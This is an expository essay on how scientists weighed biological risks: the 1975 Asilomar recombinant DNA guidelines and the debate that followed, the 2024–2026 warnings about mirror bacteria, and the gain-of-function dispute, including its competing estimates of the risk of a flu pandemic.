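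On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to unite. The next morning they overwhelmingly backed Brenner's proposal that work should resume with safeguards. Berg called a vote on the organisers' whole statement as the lunch bell rang, and Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The scientists' agreement was closer to Miller's joint acceptance than to a shared belief about the odds.

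### The rules

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. In July 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines gave each type of permitted experiment two grades, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
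| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | An altered K-12 strain of which only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

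Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, doubts that such measures would have done much against a true catastrophe. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and stricter precautions halve the rate. This would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation. The guidelines therefore suited moderate hazards, or a period when scientists were still finding out which hazards were real.

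Some biologists thought the rules were too weak. Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, who had attended Asilomar, argued that bacteria and higher organisms had evolved with little exchange of genes between them. He thought breaking down that barrier might have consequences nobody could foresee, and wanted to confine the work to a few maximum-security laboratories. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped reveal DNA's structure, attacked the guidelines in a 1976 letter to *Science*. He asked why anyone would choose a bacterium that lives inside people, and stressed that nobody can call back a new form of life. Both men worried more that the harm would be irreversible than that it was likely, so evidence that an accident was unlikely could only partly answer their objections.

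Others objected to who had made the rules. Activist scientists complained in Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* that the organisers of Asilomar had invited almost nobody but research directors. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own review board for work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Members of Congress proposed several laws, but none passed.

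On the other side, Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued that natural selection would eliminate most recombinant bacteria, because foreign genes would put them at a disadvantage. Watson kept opposing the restrictions, though he did care about laboratory accidents. In 1973, when a Yale scientist suggested that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths, Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily.

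### What changed experts' minds

In June 1977 about fifty specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could make E. coli K-12 dangerous. Many of them worked on infectious disease, whereas most of the people at Asilomar had not. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it had lost features that help wild strains survive in the gut. When volunteers swallowed large doses, it usually disappeared within days.

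The specialists also knew that a gut bacterium can cause an epidemic only if it can survive the stomach, attach to the intestine, compete with the resident bacteria, damage its host and spread to new hosts. These abilities depend on many genes, and researchers who had deliberately moved genes from disease-causing bacteria into K-12 had failed to make it virulent. A stray piece of frog or mouse DNA was much less likely to do so. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, told the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

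Much of this was already known. According to Fredrickson, the plasmid panel had made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Asilomar lacked both data and people who knew how gut infections work.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was among those who changed sides. In 1974 he halted his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum urging tighter restrictions. He then developed disabled strains of K-12. He came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and asked the NIH to relax its rules.

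The Falmouth argument did not fully address Pollack's worry that bacteria might deliver a tumour virus. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested this directly with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and is so infectious in mice that even a trace should be detectable. Their group inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They then exposed mice to the products and looked for polyoma infection.

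Chan and colleagues, members of the group, reported that phage preparations with a single copy of the viral DNA never infected mice or mouse cells. Injected preparations with two copies were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself. No preparation infected mice by mouth, the route that mattered most for a gut bacterium.

The difference between one copy and two makes sense because polyoma's DNA is a closed ring, which a researcher has to cut open to insert. To recover the virus, a cell must remove the viral DNA exactly and rejoin its ends, and a single copy has no matching sequences to guide this. When two copies lie end to end, matching stretches can pair up and recombine, which releases an intact ring. The experiment therefore gave biologists both a measurement of the risk and a reason why it was low. It also suggested that a tumour virus's DNA was far less dangerous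 inside a phage than in the virus itself, which many laboratories had handled on open benches.

Another discovery in 1977 made experiments with animal DNA seem safer. Biologists found that many animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells remove when they use the gene. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes transferred directly into *E. coli* would not produce a working protein.

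The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved most K-12 work to the lowest level of physical containment. Grace reports that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

### Did politics produce the reassurance?

Susan Wright, a historian of science, disputed this account in a 1986 paper, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* She examined the Falmouth meeting, an August 1976 meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, and a January 1978 meeting on viruses at Ascot, England. She argued that small groups of biomedical scientists had narrowed a broad question about hazards to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. They did so while Congress was considering controls and companies were hoping to make drugs with the new methods. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she claims more generally that social interests,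 rather than answers to the technical problems, settled the controversy.

Her best evidence is the transcript of the Bethesda meeting, where scientists discussed which bacteria to use in the tumour-virus test. According to Grist's account of her work, one participant conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another described the problem as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The scientists chose a weakened strain instead.

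The public also heard the reassuring message well before the evidence was published. Gorbach wrote to the NIH on 14 July 1977, and ten days later *The New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", but the Falmouth papers did not appear in a journal until 1978. Money was also at stake. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that scientists in San Francisco later broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

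The polyoma experiments stand up to this criticism fairly well. A weak strain of *E. coli* would bias any test that used live bacteria, but Chan and colleagues also tested phage and purified DNA, which don't depend on the bacteria surviving in an animal. Single copies of the viral DNA still caused no infections. Grist also wrongly claims that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal; *Science* published the group's papers in 1979.

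Wright has a stronger case on scope. The Falmouth specialists agreed about K-12, but the guidelines also had to cover what might happen if K-12 passed its plasmids to hardier bacteria. In December 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on the NIH's advisory committee objected that disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than predicted. Nobody had tested whether those strains could pass genes to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. He also saw the polyoma results as a sign of danger. This evidence didn't show that anyone had come to harm, but claims about the safety of recombinant DNA in general had gone further than the tests.

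Since then laboratories throughout the world have used the technique under looser and looser rules, in many organisms besides K-12, and the feared epidemic has not occurred. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, but notes that scientists still dispute whether the people at Asilomar should have known better. This safety record is hard to reconcile with the idea that political pressure led the experts of 1977 to overlook a serious hazard of ordinary research, although politics probably affected how soon they declared the work safe and how narrowly they framed the question. The record cannot show that they reasoned well, since people can reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons. It is also little evidence about deliberate misuse, because the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

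### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, researchers from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute brought scientists and historians back to Asilomar for a meeting that produced a statement on mirror life. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, one of the discussion leaders criticised the 1975 meeting for encouraging people to equate physical containment with safety. Containment offers little help with organisms that people intend to release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution.

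Yi's history, published the same month, emphasises who gained from the pause and who had no say in it. Berg's group had stopped its work with tumour viruses, which gave Cohen and Boyer an opportunity to clone genes first using other DNA. They later became the legal inventors of the method. Mertz gave up recombinant DNA work altogether. She thought society, rather than scientists, should decide whether it benefited from such discoveries. Neither she nor Pollack, whose telephone call had started the controversy, is on the list of participants at the 1975 conference.

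## How did the warning about mirror organisms win support, and how far does the agreement reach?

Biologists were not very worried about mirror organisms at first, but they grew more worried as they learned about the immune system. By December 2024, researchers who had accepted public money to work towards a mirror cell were asking that nobody make one. Concern about recombinant DNA had moved in the opposite direction, starting with alarm and easing as biologists learned more about gut bacteria.

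### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed units called nucleotides. Nobody knows why life uses these forms and not their mirror images.

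The molecules in a cell work by fitting together, and a reversed molecule fits its usual partners poorly, like a left hand in a right glove. Mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because our enzymes can't break it down. For a similar reason, mirror versions of proteins and DNA last longer in the body and tend to provoke a milder immune response, which drug developers value.

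A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own, with suitable food, it would live just as its ordinary counterpart does. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once and evolution works in small steps. Biologists therefore have no natural example to study and must reason about what would happen if a mirror organism came into contact with ordinary life.

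### The case for danger

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines that question for mirror bacteria, starting with the immune system. An animal's first defenders are cells that recognise invaders using receptors that are themselves handed, and these might not detect a mirror bacterium. Later defences depend on these earlier ones. To make antibodies, the body usually has to cut an invader's proteins into fragments and display them to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists know less about their immune systems.

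A mirror bacterium might therefore cause disease without the special abilities that ordinary pathogens need. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and leaks in the gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If the immune system failed to respond to mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked. The Falmouth specialists had offered the reassurance that a gut bacterium needs many genes working together to cause an epidemic, but Adamala and colleagues suggest that a bacterium the body could barely detect might not need those genes. They also suggest that it might infect an unusually wide range of species.

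Some of the main natural checks on bacteria outside the body would also fail. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, need their host's molecules to reproduce and could not use reversed ones. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, who signed the *Science* article, described this resistance as "absolutely 100 percent sure". He and his co-authors were more cautious in writing that mirror bacteria may also resist many of the organisms that eat bacteria and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce.

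Mirror bacteria would still need food, and much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many ordinary bacteria can grow on these alone. A wide range of natural environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these nutrients.

Mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species with few predators. Animals would carry them between environments, and the bacteria would evolve and diversify as they spread, repeatedly exposing people, livestock and crops to infection. In the worst case, they would cause widespread deaths in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule this out, and that even a much narrower invasion could do irreversible harm.

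They put little faith in the two remedies of 1975, physical containment and weakened bacteria. Even high-containment laboratories have accidents, weakened bacteria can evolve to overcome their weakness, and someone could deliberately remove the safeguards. A few existing antibiotics might still work against mirror bacteria, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), but nobody could treat every affected species. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California and another of the signatories, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the authors had thought of a countermeasure they believed would save the biosphere.

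Some parts of this argument are much firmer than others. Resistance to phages follows almost directly from how phages reproduce, and the claim about antibodies has some experimental support. But nobody has exposed an immune system to a whole mirror cell, which would contain many different molecules, and the predictions about ecosystems depend heavily on the comparison with invasive species. Adamala and colleagues called widespread harm plausible but did not estimate its probability.

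### From enthusiasm to alarm

In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University warned briefly that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, did not take the threat seriously. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told Ornes that twenty years ago the argument was almost purely theoretical because the technology was so far off.

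In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. One of their favourites was mirror bacteria, which might teach biologists something about the origin of life and might produce mirror-image drugs. Glass, who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* dates the workshop to 2018 and quotes Glass as saying that 80 or 90 people attended, but in that account, too, nobody objected.

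The NSF later awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients. Chinese and German funders also supported research on mirror biology.

Glass later realised that the 2019 workshop had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist, and he thought he had perhaps come closest himself. Asilomar had a similar gap in 1975, when hardly anyone present knew how gut infections work. That knowledge would have calmed people down, whereas the expertise missing in 2019 would have alarmed the workshop's participants.

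The inquiry that changed their minds began with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on biosecurity, including this question. Esvelt had pioneered a type of gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a whole wild population, and had almost immediately urged caution about using it. As he read about microbial growth, predation and immunity, he became steadily more worried about mirror life.

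Esvelt was not an expert in most of these subjects, so he looked for people who could correct him. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake. He put the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he trusted, and they couldn't find one either. "Something about it was new to every person," Relman told Ornes.

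Relman then worked with Szostak, Adamala and others to see whether anyone could make a case that mirror life was not a mortal threat. From late 2023 they did this formally, presenting experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asking them to refute it.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no reason why a reversed molecule should matter, because mammals can make antibodies against a molecule of any shape. When he looked more closely, he found a problem that arises before antibodies come into play. If the body's first defenses failed to detect the bacterium, its ability to make antibodies might not help. Glass had a similar experience in early 2024, when Relman visited him with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. Glass started out thinking the threat couldn't be real, and felt increasingly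 ill as they went through the arguments. He realised that much of his own work over the previous twenty years might have been helping to bring the catastrophe about.

The group briefed the White House, the British government and the United Nations, among others, and in December 2024 it published a 299-page technical report and a *Science* article with 38 authors. Asimov Press counted 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates among the report's authors. Most of the article's authors said they had been "initially skeptical".

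This is fairly good evidence that the argument is hard to refute. The people who tried and failed came from several disciplines, and some were giving up a goal they had worked towards for years. It is weaker evidence about what biologists in general think. The organisers chose whom to consult, and 38 signatures don't show how many specialists heard the argument and remained unconvinced.

Open Philanthropy's role also counts a little against the consensus on Miller's condition of social diversity, which includes diversity of funding. It paid for Esvelt's early inquiry, and one of its staff helped to persuade Glass. Under its new name, it is among the funders of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that the scientists set up to continue the work. Open Philanthropy follows effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it will do the most good, and whose critics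 complain that it neglects present injustices for the sake of the long term. A funder that looks for catastrophic risks is more likely to find one, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How wide is the agreement?

Institutions took up the warning quickly. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 produced a statement on mirror life, and 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an appeal on the subject by April. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charitable funders have announced that they won't fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

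In February 2026 the WHO judged that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, and saw few likely benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. On 9 March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief titled *Mirror Life*. The board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as "extraordinarily high". It asked governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could make such an organism.

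These endorsements overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. The WHO relied on the *Science* article and its technical report, which it called the first in-depth assessment of the risks. Matthew Nicotra, who signed the article, also co-wrote a guide for policymakers that the research organisation RAND published in November 2026. The endorsements show that well-informed people find the argument credible when they read it, but not that several groups examined the biology independently and reached the same answer.

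Agreement was weaker when people with a wider range of views met. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington, which the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had requested and paid for. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what individual participants said and does not present it as a consensus. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views on it varied. Another thought it too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. Wagstaff, who had helped to persuade Glass, called for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments.

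James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told Ornes that on the available evidence "no one really believes" that people should make mirror life. Even the best-known critic nearly agrees. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, accepts that a ban on creating anything that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. But he would forbid only dangerous organisms, of either handedness, whereas Adamala and colleagues, writing in *Science*, would forbid every mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

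### What the critics dispute

Zhu's main objection is about timing. He told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and much of the evidence supports him. BBC Science Focus reported that, as of 2025, biologists had not made even an ordinary self-replicating cell from scratch. The signatories also think mirror life is at least a decade away. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) includes estimates of up to 50. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who signed the *Science* article, is unusual in suggesting that the danger may be much closer.

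Zhu argues that limiting basic research now would be premature, as it would have been to ban molecular cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin. The comparison only partly supports him, because biologists cloned the insulin gene within a few years of the 1974 moratorium. But they had set a date for a meeting at which they could lift that moratorium, and nobody has proposed such a date for mirror life. The signatories see the delay before mirror life is possible as a chance to set rules before anyone can break them. If they are right about the danger, the delay is a reason to move carefully but hardly justifies doing nothing.

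Ratmir Derda, a chemist at the University of Alberta, and several colleagues challenged the biology in a letter responding to the *Science* article. Besides proteins and DNA, bacteria contain glycans, which are complex carbohydrates whose handedness is much less consistent in known life. Both left- and right-handed forms occur even in pathogens, and the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone.

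This is probably the most useful objection, because it identifies a specific step that could fail. Hand's reasoning partly answers it. Handedness matters at several stages of an immune response, so an immune system that recognises some of the bacterium's sugars might still fail to kill it. Experiments are needed to find out how much recognition would be enough, and both sides favour the same kind, which would not require a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues recommended studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, and participants in the National Academies workshop suggested testing agreed components in animals.

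Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts the ecological part of the argument. He told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Bernard Davis said much the same about recombinant bacteria, but those carried foreign genes that gave them no benefit. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding food, but argue that freedom from phages and predators might more than make up for it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A participant at the workshop added that biologists' data come from organisms that survived, not the many in the fossil record that didn't, so the data may overstate a new organism's chance of success.

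Ellington ranks mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity, but he also told Ornes that the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown, and he wants the discussion to continue. Esvelt thinks no one has yet seriously tried to refute the claim that mirror life could wipe out everything, and the same gaps in knowledge lead him to call for an indefinite pause.

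These exchanges reflect a disagreement about who has to prove what. The signatories want mirror organisms forbidden until someone produces good evidence that they would be safe. Zhu wants rules that tighten or loosen as knowledge accumulates, and objects to hard limits based on hypothetical dangers. Evidence about mirror molecules could change either side's view, but only making a mirror bacterium and observing it would settle the matter. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere faced the same difficulty.

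The medical argument conflicts with the warning less than it may seem to. Mirror drugs are promising because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them weakly, and Zhu acknowledges that the same properties could make some mirror organisms harmful. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for purposes such as drug research. They concluded that chemists could make these molecules without mirror bacteria, which leaves the bacteria with little commercial value. One signatory, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins.

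### Where to stop

Experts still disagree about the research that comes before a mirror organism, especially work on the mirror ribosome. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins from amino acids. A mirror ribosome would assemble mirror proteins, and Zhu expects it to greatly speed up the search for new drugs. His group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from succeeding.

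Adamala thinks the ribosome is the natural place to stop, because getting from a working mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a wide gap between the two, because a living cell is vastly more complicated than any molecular system researchers can now make. He wants people to distinguish mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life, and to judge the ribosome as molecular biology.

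The 2024 article recommended preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, but it did not name the ribosome, which leaves open whether making a mirror ribosome is a red line. The WHO reports that it is one "for some scientists". At the National Academies workshop, one participant thought that significant technical hurdles might remain even after someone had made a mirror ribosome. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he too said that making one might be a red line.

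Ellington's position shows that people can disagree about the odds of catastrophe and still agree on which research to forbid. Adamala and Zhu disagree mainly about how much time would pass between the creation of a mirror ribosome and that of a mirror organism. If the time is short, a rule that forbids only the organism could apply too late to stop anyone, but if it is long, a ban on the ribosome would give up medical research for little gain in safety.

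Zhu has proposed a different checkpoint, the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness that researchers assemble from its parts. He argues that a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to write rules afterward, and would know more by then. Everyone could see when researchers had reached this checkpoint, but the proposal is safe only if Zhu is right about the time remaining, which Adamala disputes. Zhu and more than a dozen other researchers have also begun drafting voluntary limits that would apply to molecules and organisms of either handedness.

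Some preparation can go ahead without agreement on where to draw the line. Adamala and colleagues recommended work on detecting mirror bacteria, and in November 2026 Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to do this.

Smith told Ornes that scientists, policymakers and ethicists still have to work out how much research to permit and who will enforce the rules. The United States has partly answered these questions. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote extends this to the creation of mirror organisms. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions that receive no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping such research nationwide would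 take further legislation.

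## Why do experts still disagree about gain-of-function research?

Gain-of-function research, the main subject of the American policy of July 2026, has divided experts since 2011. David Relman, who warned about mirror life, has also taken part in this dispute. Few biologists defend making a mirror organism, but many leading virologists defend experiments that enhance flu viruses.

### What counts as a gain of function

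In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Examples include a bacterium that makes human insulin and a flu virus that a vaccine maker has adapted to grow in eggs, though such a virus usually becomes weaker in people. The policy dispute concerns only the small fraction of gain-of-function research that may make a pathogen more dangerous.

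Even people who wanted to stop those experiments disliked the name "gain-of-function". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby wrote in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that the term "can be too broad and can mislead". They preferred the term "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new microbes that would probably be both virulent in people and good at spreading between them.

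The term "gain-of-function research" causes disputes because it is so broad. A scientist can hear a call to restrict it as an attack on vaccine work, while someone else can hear a defence of it as a defence of making pandemic viruses. A narrower term removes some of the confusion, but someone then has to judge, before the experiment, whether its product would be dangerous to people.

### The bird flu papers

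H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form that spread between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. The US government had funded both teams. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

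Both men had already sent papers to journals. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone repeat the work to do harm. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* calls this recommendation unprecedented for publicly funded research. After a second review, the journals published both studies in 2012.

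In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then ended it, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that they had defended the research as safe and important from the start. Berg's committee had also asked its own profession to stop work in 1974, but it did so because it could not rule out a disaster. The flu researchers paused to allow time for public debate, so ending the pause did not show that anyone had changed their mind.

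### Two statements in one month

In 2014 a series of accidents shifted attention from misuse to safety. Some of the best American laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), which Lipsitch had organised, called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. It suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

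Its 18 original signatories included Inglesby, Relman, the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright and the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm. Most were laboratory scientists or epidemiologists, but some came from law and ethics, according to *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, published by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre that Osterholm directs. Four signatories were just finishing terms on the NSABB.

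A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks. Its members said they were confident that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely, and they called such research essential. They also warned that risk-benefit analyses are hard to do accurately, because the results of research are often unexpected and build up over time. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* lists Fouchier and Kawaoka among the first 36 signatories, along with other prominent virologists, including Christian Drosten, Peter Palese and Vincent Racaniello, and the Nobel laureate Peter Doherty.

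The signatories disagreed with each other more than their statements show. The Cambridge group's statement was about creating new pandemic viruses, while its rivals' was about research on dangerous pathogens in general. A person could consistently agree with both, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale signed both. He and Arturo Casadevall, another member of the Cambridge group, explained in a submission published in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that they did not support a moratorium. The groups mainly disagreed about what to do while nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk. The Cambridge group wanted to stop until someone produced one, whereas the virologists doubted that anyone could and wanted to continue.

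In October 2014 the American government temporarily sided with the Cambridge group. It paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Officials identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, out of more than 250 projects on these viruses funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

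### Estimates that differ by a factor of 40 million

Lipsitch and Inglesby then published a rough estimate as an example for others to improve. It concerned research on a virulent flu virus that could spread between people, conducted in a biosafety level 3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment.

1. American laboratories at this level had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
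2. Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of about 0.01% to 0.1%.
3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about seven billion. If between 1% and 60% of those infected died, the pandemic would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people.
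4. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

(Lipsitch and Inglesby first printed slightly different totals, including a minimum of 2 million deaths, and later corrected them.) An expected death toll is an average over many imagined years. In nearly all of them nobody dies, and in a very few the number of deaths is enormous.

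In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier applied the same accident reports to his own laboratory.

1. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one in 70,000 person-years.
2. His staff worked in pairs and handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets. He assumed that these and other precautions made infection at least ten times less likely.
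3. He cut the remaining risk by 65% because his staff were vaccinated, and by a further 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure. That left one infection per ten million person-years, or one per million years for a laboratory with ten workers.
4. For the chance of further spread, he began with the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because vaccines and drugs would reduce the amount of virus a worker gave off, by 100 again because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about a hundred to one at most, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people.
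5. Multiplying everything together, he expected an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier estimated that a laboratory worker would infect one other person once every 33 billion years. The Earth is about five billion years old, and he called the risk negligible. On his reasoning, the wait for a pandemic would be even longer.

The table sets out where the two estimates part, for a laboratory with ten workers.

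| Input | 2014 estimate | 2015 estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year, from accident reports | 0.2% | under 0.014% | 14 times |
| Extra containment | no adjustment | divide by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | no adjustment | cut by 65% | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs against infection | no adjustment | cut by 80% | 5 times |
| Less virus given off | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 times |
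| Quarantine | no adjustment | divide by 100 | 100 times |
| Poorer spread in people | no adjustment | divide by 2 | 2 times |
| Yearly chance that an infection spreads | 0.01% to 0.1% | at most 0.000000003% | about 40 million times |

The gap in the first row comes from leaving out the four non-viral infections and counting ten workers instead of the average of 34. Together, the assumptions about infection account for a factor of about 2,000, and those about further spread account for a factor of 20,000.

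Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, challenged nearly every step. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true yearly rate could still be as high as three divided by 2,044, or 0.15%, almost the figure they had used. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

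Their most damaging objection concerns accidents that nobody notices. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone knows about the exposure. In three of the American incidents of 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. If quarantine works as well as Fouchier describes but one infection in ten goes unnoticed, those unnoticed infections alone leave a tenth of the original risk, so quarantine reduces the total about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. A missed exposure would also prevent timely treatment with antiviral drugs, but multiplying the effects of the safeguards assumes that they fail independently.

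Citing earlier work by Toby Ord and others, they added that a very low estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it. If there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the real yearly risk is 0.01%, that possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in ten million, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

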